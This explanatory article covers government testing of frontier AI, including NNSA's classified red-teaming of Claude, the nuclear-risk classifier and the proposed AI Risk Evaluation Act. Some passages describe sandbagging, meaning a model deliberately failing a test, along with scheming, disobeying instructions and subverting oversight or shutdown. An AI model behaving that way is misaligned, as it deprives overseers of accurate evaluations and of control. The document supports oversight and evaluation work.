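# Government Testing of Frontier AI for Weapons Capabilities and Dangerous Behaviour

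## What government testing of frontier AI is and how it began

State agencies test frontier AI models to find out whether the models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or could act dangerously themselves. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The United States and the United Kingdom began setting up bodies for this work in 2023. Most of the testing depends on voluntary agreements with companies, and some of it takes place in secret. Several proposals in the US Congress would make testing compulsory.

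Developers already test their own models before release. One reason for a government to test them again is that it has secret knowledge the developers lack. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, and therefore dangerous, an examiner has to know the correct answer, which the state keeps secret from nearly everyone, including AI companies. A company can check its model against textbooks and published papers but not against the weapons programme's records.

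The other reason for government testing is that it is independent of the companies. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its safety report describes its own product. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, said that government "has a responsibility to evaluate" the potential impacts of AI. The Office of Senator Luján's summary of a 2023 bill, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, makes a more practical argument that the department is the only federal agency with the computers and data to build and test advanced AI. Luján sponsored the bill and was making the case for it, and his office's summary compares the department with other agencies, not with the companies.

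### What the tests look for

Agencies test three different things, and a good result on one says little about the others.

- A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers might give it a practice program with a planted bug, on a computer with no outside connection, and see whether it finds the bug.
- A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections stop misuse. Testers might take one request that the developer has trained the model to refuse, put it in a hundred different wordings, and count the refusals.
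- A dangerous-behaviour evaluation looks at what a model does unprompted. Testers might set it an office task, tell it to leave a certain folder closed, and check afterwards whether it opened the folder and whether it admits to having done so.

Capability tests on the public version of a model can give misleading results, because when the model refuses to answer, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a version with reduced safeguards or none. Tests of that version show what the model can do in the worst case, when its safeguards have failed or been removed, rather than what an ordinary user would encounter.

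Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available means. A model that answers a dangerous question might provide little uplift, since a library might hold the same answer. If 30 of 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task with a search engine, and 45 of another 100 complete it with the search engine and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The figure depends heavily on who the volunteers are. A model that greatly helps a novice may add nothing for a specialist, and the reverse can also be true.

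Much of the testing is red teaming, in which experts try to get a model to produce harmful output or behave harmfully. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's main directive on AI, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Red teamers improvise, which helps them find unexpected failures but makes it hard to compare models. Fixed sets of questions, which a computer can run and mark, make comparison easier but are less suited to finding failures that nobody expected.

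In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives the agency access to a model before its public release, while there is still time to fix a fault or withhold the model. However, the testers may have only days or weeks, and the developer is often still changing the version they test.

### Secrecy and the agencies

Classified information is information that the state restricts to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. The government grants a clearance after investigating a person's background. On most subjects, an official decides whether to classify information and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm disclosure would do. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. On a plain reading, this rule covers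 such information in a private physicist's notebook, and it may also cover the output of an AI model that pieces together a weapon secret from open sources. A company that questioned its own model thoroughly enough about nuclear weapons could produce secrets that its staff are not cleared to read.

Five kinds of institution do most of the work in the two countries:

- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Department of Energy, runs the US nuclear weapons programme and tests models for nuclear risk.
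- The national laboratories, 17 research centres under the same department, supply the scientists, the computers and the secure buildings.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models for the Commerce Department under agreements with their developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and secures national security networks, and it tests what models can do in hacking.
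- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models for the British government.

### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the government to build its own tools for testing AI and required companies to give the government the results of their own tests.

The White House gave the Department of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to plan and, as far as existing money allowed, build tools to evaluate whether a model's output could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The department had to design the tools for existing models and those expected in the near future, and to do the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". That condition addresses the worry that knowing how well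 a model can help with a weapon is also useful to someone building one.

The Commerce Department was to collect the reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order used this term for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its public version had safeguards. Because nobody can measure such risks before a model exists, the order also provisionally required reports on any model trained with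 more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Companies above the threshold had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their red teaming. Until the Commerce Department issued guidance on how to test, they had to report results on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself, but not on nuclear weapons.

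The order required companies to report any red teaming they had done, but it did not require them to do any or give any agency the right to examine a model. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply for national defence.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice of a follow-up rule proposed that September. Under the proposed rule, companies would have reported every quarter on the past three months and their plans for the next six. A company that dropped out of scope would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports in a row with nothing new in them.

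The Department of Energy also met its deadline, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), which reported in July that the department was using its new facilities to evaluate models. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that by October the department had used its tools to test "models' risk to nuclear security" and NNSA had begun classified tests of Anthropic's model Claude. It also reported that companies had given Commerce the results of their red teaming, and that the AI Safety Institute had begun pre-deployment testing under agreements with two developers. Both documents are the administration's accounts of its own work. They show that testing had begun but give no results, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the tests were good.

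### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, a year after the order, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which set out what each agency should test for. The AI Safety Institute became the industry's main point of contact and led the unclassified testing on every subject except nuclear risk. Agencies with secret expertise were to do the classified testing, divided by type of weapon.

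| Who was to test | For what | Setting | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models acting harmfully on their own | Unclassified | Preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before release, by 22 April 2025 |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Hacking | Classified | Ability to test rapidly and systematically, by 21 February 2025 |
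| Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified | The same ability by 21 February 2025, first evaluations by 22 April 2025 |
| Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, with the AI Safety Institute | Biological and chemical weapons | Classified | Roadmap by 22 May 2025, Energy Department pilot project by 21 July 2025 |

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA was to maintain facilities that could run tests with Restricted Data, and the technical and legal means to move a company's model into them quickly. Testers cannot enter classified questions into a service running on a company's ordinary servers, so tests that use classified information require moving the model. NNSA was to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It was to test the model as received and, where appropriate, after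 fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow subject, in case that brought out more ability.

The agencies were to move more slowly on biological and chemical weapons, with a plan and a pilot before any regular testing. The White House hinted at the reason when it required the plan to include safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the evaluations "as offensive capability development". Treaties ban both classes of weapon outright, so a secret government laboratory that measures how well AI can help make them can raise suspicions that a nuclear weapons laboratory does not raise in a state that openly has nuclear weapons.

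Dangerous behaviour received less attention than weapons capabilities. The AI Safety Institute was to check whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", but none of the classified programmes covered deception or disobedience as such. Testing was divided among agencies according to the classified knowledge they already held, and none had a body of such knowledge about how AI models misbehave.

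The memorandum described both the institute's tests and the complementary classified tests as voluntary, and it made the institute's first tests "subject to private sector cooperation". The government could use the 2023 order to require reports on tests it had not run, but it could run its own tests only on models that companies chose to provide.

Agencies had 30 days to share their test results with the AI Safety Institute, as far as secrecy allowed. The institute and the Department of Energy were each to report to the President by 21 July 2025 and yearly after that. The department was also to advise whether a model needed correction, for instance to keep it from disclosing Restricted Data. The instructions on testing did not call for a public version of either report.

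### What ended in 2025 and in 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed the President's instruction to the Commerce Department to demand reports from developers, at a time when the quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, which is a statute, eliminate the tools the Department of Energy had already built, or cancel the AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements with developers.

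Three days later the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It did not name NSM-25, but the memorandum was still open to review because its opening lines say it fulfils a task set by Executive Order 14110. Every deadline in the table above fell after the change of president, the earliest by a month, so an administration that had just revoked the parent order was left to carry out the testing plan.

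The memorandum remained formally in place for another sixteen months. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The stated reasons had little to do with testing. In a fact sheet released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the older memorandum "outdated" and complained that it had burdened the government's adoption of AI and made the government dependent on single suppliers.

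The replacement also sets testing tasks, but they mostly concern AI that the government uses. By 3 October 2026 the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. By the same date several agencies were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and attack, possibly including joint red-team exercises. The published text makes no agency responsible for testing commercial models for nuclear, biological or chemical risk. The White House also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, which may contain a division of labour like that of 2024.

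## The nuclear weapons agency's classified tests of Claude

NNSA began testing Claude, the family of AI models made by the US company Anthropic, in April 2024, before the October 2024 memorandum made such work one of the agency's formal tasks. It started with Claude 3 Sonnet and ran the tests in a top secret computing environment.

Anthropic disclosed the tests that November, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. It had prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud-computing business. The pilot was to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

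NNSA's specialists red-teamed the models to find out whether someone could misuse them to develop a weapon. Very little else about the method is public. Neither side has said how many people took part or whether they tested a version with reduced safeguards.

To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance" from its tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with that model. A developer that knows its model did badly, but not on which questions, has no obvious way to fix the fault. In 2025 the two organisations worked on a way around this.

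### From secret knowledge to a working filter

They built a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. This one reads conversations with Claude and separates worrying ones about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025 and described how the two sides had made it:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in the secure environment for a year.
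2. Drawing on what they had learned, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless.
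5. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the correct labels.
6. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.
7. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a percentage of real Claude conversations.

The second step did the most to get around the secrecy, because a list of warning signs can be much less sensitive than the knowledge behind it. Bank clerks who are taught to watch for repeated cash deposits just under the reporting limit can spot a money launderer without knowing about any investigation or understanding the launderer's business. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers could build a filter for dangerous questions without learning the answers.

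The artificial prompts also let Anthropic avoid giving its users' conversations to a weapons agency. A spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for generating the prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put their number at more than 300.

### What the test results can support

In preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported these as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and later corrected the error. The distinction matters because a miss may leave a dangerous conversation unnoticed, while a false alarm puts an innocent student or engineer under suspicion.

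Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless prompts, but the three published percentages narrow it to a small range. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, its overall error rate was 5.2% multiplied by the harmful share of the prompts. The published error rate was 3.8%, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful and roughly a quarter were harmless. For example, a set of 231 harmful and 85 harmless prompts, with 12 of the harmful ones missed, would reproduce the published figures exactly. If the percentages come from the full set of "more than 300" prompts, the number of harmless ones was probably between 80 and 100.

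That is a small number on which to base a claim of no false alarms. If the classifier's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it raises none in *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any lower rate, a clean result would occur more than 5% of the time, so it cannot rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

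With 85 harmless prompts, the limit is 3/85, or about 3.5%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 35,000 false alarms. The figure would be about 38,000 with 80 prompts and 30,000 with 100.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. They also apply only to conversations like those in the test, which were presumably about nuclear subjects. Someone asking Claude for a recipe is much less likely to set off the classifier. But dangerous conversations are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose there are ten dangerous conversations among a million harmless ones about nuclear subjects. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. At one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, it would also flag 100 harmless ones, so about one flag in 11 would be real. At the upper limit of 3.5%, about one flag in 3,700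 would be real. To show by this method that the rate is below one in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

The detection rate is also uncertain, though less so. Twelve misses in 231 prompts are consistent with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9%.

Two features of the test probably made the results look better than they should have. The rule of three assumes independent prompts, but prompts generated from a common stock of examples tend to resemble one another, so these 85 may provide less information than 85 independent ones would. Anthropic also improved the classifier over several rounds of testing and did not report whether it had reserved new prompts for the final measurement. If it had not, the classifier was partly tested on prompts it had been adjusted to handle. However, the people checking the labels knew the classified information,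 an advantage no outside laboratory could have offered.

### Early use on real conversations

The classifier produced false alarms when it was used on real conversations. Anthropic reported that events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and that the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The company had taken the test result as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. News is a slightly different category, but the episode shows how easily a test set can omit a category. Anthropic wrote that its artificial prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas real conversations often fall in between.

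A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviews many flagged conversations together. With that added context, it correctly recognised the wrongly flagged conversations as discussions of current events. This second stage makes a moderate false-alarm rate more tolerable, because the classifier only has to reduce the number of conversations for it to review. However, the second stage could also clear a conversation that the classifier had rightly flagged. Anthropic published no error rates for the two stages combined.

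Anthropic also reported successes, but its example came from its own staff, and it did not report catching anyone outside the company. Its red teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test, but a real spy or smuggler would try to make their prompts look harmless.

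The announcement described the classifier as an experimental addition to the company's monitoring. Anthropic did not say that a flag stops Claude from answering, so a user may receive the answer before anyone reviews the conversation.

### What remains secret

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the red-teaming results. When Anthropic disclosed the pilot in 2024, it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but it gave Axios no results. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of NNSA's evaluations and runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own.

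It is not publicly known whether any version of Claude gives real help to someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. The decision to build a classifier suggests that NNSA saw a risk in existing models, but it could equally have been a precaution against future ones.

Anthropic disclosed much more about biological weapons in the same document. It described a trial in which people with access to the model performed about twice as well as a control group, and added that experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Readers can dispute the trial's design or the conclusion drawn from it. The document has only one paragraph on nuclear weapons, which reports no findings. Anthropic still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help a moderately resourced state with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public has to take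 the nuclear part of that conclusion on trust, because Anthropic ran no nuclear tests itself and the agency released no results.

Anthropic has also not said what percentage of conversations the classifier monitors, how often it raises a false alarm in use, or how many of its flags have proved correct. None of these figures would obviously reveal anything about a weapon.

### Is weapons knowledge the right thing to guard?

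One objection to the project is that a chatbot has little to add. The basic science of nuclear weapons is eighty years old, and the United States built its first bombs in 1945 and North Korea tested one in 2006 without help from chatbots. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) also gave grounds for doubt in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, although they did not discuss the classifier. They wrote that a group without state backing could possibly build a crude device from information that is already public. Such a group lacks the nuclear material, which governments keep behind guards and fortified barriers, and probably could not build a modern weapon even with it.

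If that is right, a filter on weapons questions does little to stop terrorists, because lack of knowledge is not what holds them back. A state, though, may be able to make its own material, and would then spend more of its time on design and engineering problems. Other states succeeded without AI, but AI could still help the next one considerably, for example by shortening a ten-year programme to seven years.

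But a state is also the user best able to avoid the filter. It can use its own computers to run an open-weight model, which is one the developer has released for anyone to download and run. Case Lackner and Kara noted that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on such models. Anthropic's classifier covers only Claude, so its value depends on how far Claude is ahead of the best open-weight model in nuclear matters. Nobody has published a comparison.

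The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, held workshops with the Vienna centre during 2025 that brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts. Its *Research Update* (2026), published on 30 January, acknowledged that progress is difficult without nuclear expertise and highly classified information. It argued that researchers can avoid this difficulty by studying what comes before a weapon is built, which is the security of nuclear materials and facilities. The experts at the workshops considered the two gravest outcomes to be the theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that releases radiation from a plant. Researchers can study whether a model makes either one easier without knowing how any weapon works.

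Case Lackner and Kara divided such an attack into three phases: choosing a target, planning and acquiring the skills, and carrying it out. Workshop participants generally expected models to help most with the first two. Licensing applications, environmental reviews and court records contain a great deal of information about civilian nuclear sites. There is too much of it, and it is too technical, for most people to use, but a model could read all of it. Participants expected this to speed up familiar kinds of attack more than create new ones. Some pointed out that earlier software could also sift large amounts of data, so the extra help from the newest models is uncertain. The workshops collected expert opinion and did not measure uplift from any model.

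The Forum's approach still depends on secret information more than the Forum suggests. The Forum notes in its own update that much of the information about security procedures, weak points and likely threats at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for developers to design good tests or decide what counts as dangerous. Plant operators and regulators in many countries hold these secrets, rather than one weapons agency. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the group also releases its own material in this field only after experts have reviewed it, because an article about the danger could be useful to an attacker.

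The Forum, whose members are AI companies, funded the workshops that led to Case Lackner and Kara's paper. They conclude that responsibility for reducing these risks will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community, and so mostly on people other than AI developers. Their argument is reasonable, since a power station has to withstand attackers who use any model, including those with no safeguards, but the conclusion is also convenient for the Forum.

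The two approaches cover different dangers. Research on facilities deals with theft and sabotage, and people without clearances can take part in most of it. It says little about governments that make their own nuclear material and want help designing a weapon, and judging a model's answers about weapon design still requires an agency like NNSA. The classifier, in turn, may miss preparations for theft or sabotage. NNSA wrote its indicators to separate weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, and a user who patiently asks about the layout of a power station could seem harmless. Outsiders cannot tell whether the indicators cover this case without seeing the list.

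### Adoption and the break of 2026

Anthropic intended the classifier as a model for the industry. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses one, though a company could do so without publicising it. In January 2026, five months after the announcement, the Forum listed classifiers among several possible safeguards but did not report that any member had adopted one for nuclear risk.

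Other developers may find the method harder to adopt than the spokesperson implied. Anthropic could describe the method to its competitors, but the indicator list came from NNSA, and Anthropic itself proposed that each developer build its safeguards in partnership with the agency. A second company would therefore need NNSA's time and trust as well as Anthropic's instructions.

In a later, separate dispute, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its rules against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that could keep military suppliers from working with it.

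The President had given agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, asked the agency what this meant for its work. An NNSA spokesperson replied that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". An official could have read the order as exempting the tests, since testing a model for danger is different from relying on it for daily work, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did. Neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the nuclear tests stopped, continued or resumed.

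Anthropic's later publications do not show whether the tests had ended. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risk. In February, the weapons thresholds against which Anthropic judges its models covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but by June they covered only chemical and biological weapons. The missing section is weak evidence that the tests had ended, because Anthropic had never published their results. Even if the partnership ended, Anthropic could have kept using the classifier, which it runs on its own systems. Keeping the classifier up to date may be harder without the partnership, because the indicators came from red teaming of models that Anthropic has since replaced with much more capable ones.

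## The bill to put mandatory testing in the Department of Energy

NNSA could test Claude only because Anthropic agreed to it, and in 2026 a dispute over military use put the arrangement in doubt. A bill in the US Senate would make this kind of testing mandatory. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and the developers of the largest models would have to take part.

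### Who would have to take part

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure President Biden's 2023 order used for its reporting rule. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company is covered as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. A start-up that downloads a very large open-weight model and retrains it for legal work is probably covered too, since the bill has no exemption for small firms.

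Developers would have to give the department, on request, whatever it needs to run the programme. The bill's list includes:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights, which are the parameter values that training produced
- the interface engine, or other software that puts the model to use
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

The weights are the most sensitive item. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without its developer and train away its safeguards. Having the weights would help the department, because it has to run classified tests on its own secure machines. But a thief who got into one government system might then take every leading American model at once. The bill has no rules on how the department must store the weights, what else it may do with them, or when it must delete them.

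Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on his chemical facility security blog, objected that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what it receives, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The worry about Freedom of Information requests is probably overstated, because that act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information. The worry about the department sharing on its own initiative is stronger. Other laws punish officials who leak trade secrets to the public, but it is less clear that they would stop the department from lending a company's model to another agency or to its own researchers.

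### The compute threshold

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text would need

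6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

and the bill would cover it. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the bill would not, although the smaller model would probably be almost as capable. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. One that uses 50 billion at a time would come to about an eighth of the threshold on the same text, however many parameters it had in total.

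A fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it, and the department has to deal with more models that are no longer exceptional. As training methods improve, developers need less computing for the same level of ability. If methods became twice as efficient every year, matching the 500-billion-parameter model's abilities would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, already below the threshold, and 3 × 10²⁵ after two. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. In KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), Andrew Caprio, a congressional aide, said the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with American models.

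The second kind of ageing is worse for a testing programme, because the department can quickly test a harmless model that the definition covers but cannot demand a dangerous one that falls outside it. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. This requirement keeps the department from widening its own reach, but it also makes the threshold likely to stay at 10²⁶ long after that figure has stopped making sense.

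### A ban without a pass mark

The bill bars anyone from deploying a covered system unless they take part in the programme and give the department what it requests. Deploying means selling the system, releasing it (including as open source), or otherwise giving anyone outside the company access to it.

The bill contains no safety criteria and no approval step, so the ban is less strict than some press accounts suggested. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval". Under the bill, a developer could lawfully release a model even if the tests showed that it gave real help with a weapon. The ban would apply if the developer withheld its training data, even if the model were harmless.

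In practice the Secretary might have more power than this suggests. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, no limit on requests for material, and no way for developers to appeal. A department that disliked what it found could keep asking for more material and hold up a release for months. Coyle called the arrangement "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation, though the power to delay releases does not make that outcome certain.

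The timing is also unclear. The ban has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply from the day of enactment, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. It could be read as stopping every release for three months, or as taking existing chatbots offline. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended either, but a cautious company lawyer would have to consider both.

The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, so a 90-day violation would cost at least $90 million. That minimum is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A large developer in a close race might find it cheaper to pay than to wait. However, the bill sets no maximum, so a court could perhaps impose far more. Even the minimum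 would bankrupt many start-ups within weeks. A foreign developer with no American assets could ignore the fine.

### What the department would test for

The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk of weaponisation by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government
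- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets
- scheming behaviour
- an attempt to carry out any of these.

The bill does not define weaponisation or contain the words "nuclear", "biological" or "chemical". The department would have to decide which weapons to test for and whether a lone American poisoner counts as an "adversary of the United States Government".

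The bill lists seven forms of loss of control. In the first six, an AI system acts contrary to its instructions, deviates from its operators' rules, alters its safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The seventh is any other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, and it is the only one that mentions harm. Read literally, the definition covers both a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100 and a model that disables its own off switch. A count of such incidents would mean little unless the department graded them by severity. One advantage of the broad definition is that testers could record minor breaches of instructions or rules without first proving that they were dangerous.

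Scheming is behaviour that deceives a system's designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight. A model that deliberately failed a hacking test to seem harmless would be scheming, but testers would see the same wrong answers from a model that lacked the skill. One way to tell the two apart is to give the model some further training on the task and see whether the missing skill appears suspiciously fast. To do that, testers need the weights or the developer's help, so the hand-over list is useful here.

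The clause on civil liberties and labour markets is much harder to turn into a test. Whether a model erodes the labour market depends on how millions of people and companies use it, which no laboratory can observe before release.

The bill calls for "standardized and classified testing" without distinguishing subjects that need secrecy from those that do not. A test of whether a model lies about an office task could be as secret as a test of what it knows about warheads. Where feasible, the department would also arrange blind evaluations, in which the testers presumably would not know whose model they had, and classified assessments by independent third parties. The stated purpose is "to maintain transparency and reliability", although classifying an assessment does little for transparency. Red teams would have to match the jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) expected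 from skilled attackers. The bill does not specify whether that work would be classified.

Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found in its model, which sounds like more than the high-level metrics that NNSA gave Anthropic. But parts of a report on nuclear risk might contain Restricted Data, and the bill doesn't provide for clearing the developer's staff to read them. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal promised research that would give the public the information it needs to benefit from AI. But the bill doesn't require a public version of anything, so the public would be informed only if Congress or the companies chose to publish what they received.

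### The plan for Congress and superintelligence

The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI within 360 days of enactment, and update it at least once a year. If the department used its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models, analyse the results and write the recommendation.

The plan would have to summarise the test results, including any signs that models can copy themselves or automate AI development. It would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously. It would also advise on whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. The bill's stated purpose is to supply evidence for later decisions, and it does not itself license anyone. The programme would end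 after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and it could potentially change itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Matching people at most tasks is a fairly low bar, since many writers reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems far beyond any human. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

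The bill grants no power to nationalise, but a developer would be giving its weights to a department that might be drafting plans to take it over. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to volunteer as little as possible.

### Is the Energy Department the right tester?

Neither senator explained in the press release why the testing should be in the Department of Energy. The findings of an earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* of 2024, better support the choice. They list more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the national laboratories, the department's classified and unclassified supercomputers, and NNSA's data on strategic weapons, which they describe as the foremost in the world. Few other institutions could test a frontier model against secret weapons knowledge, and NNSA has already done so with Claude.

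That argument is very strong for nuclear weapons, and reasonably strong for threats to the electricity grid, which the department already works to protect. It is weak for most of the other subjects. Knowing how a warhead works does not help anyone recognise a scheming model, and the department has no obvious advantage over other agencies in studying labour markets or civil liberties.

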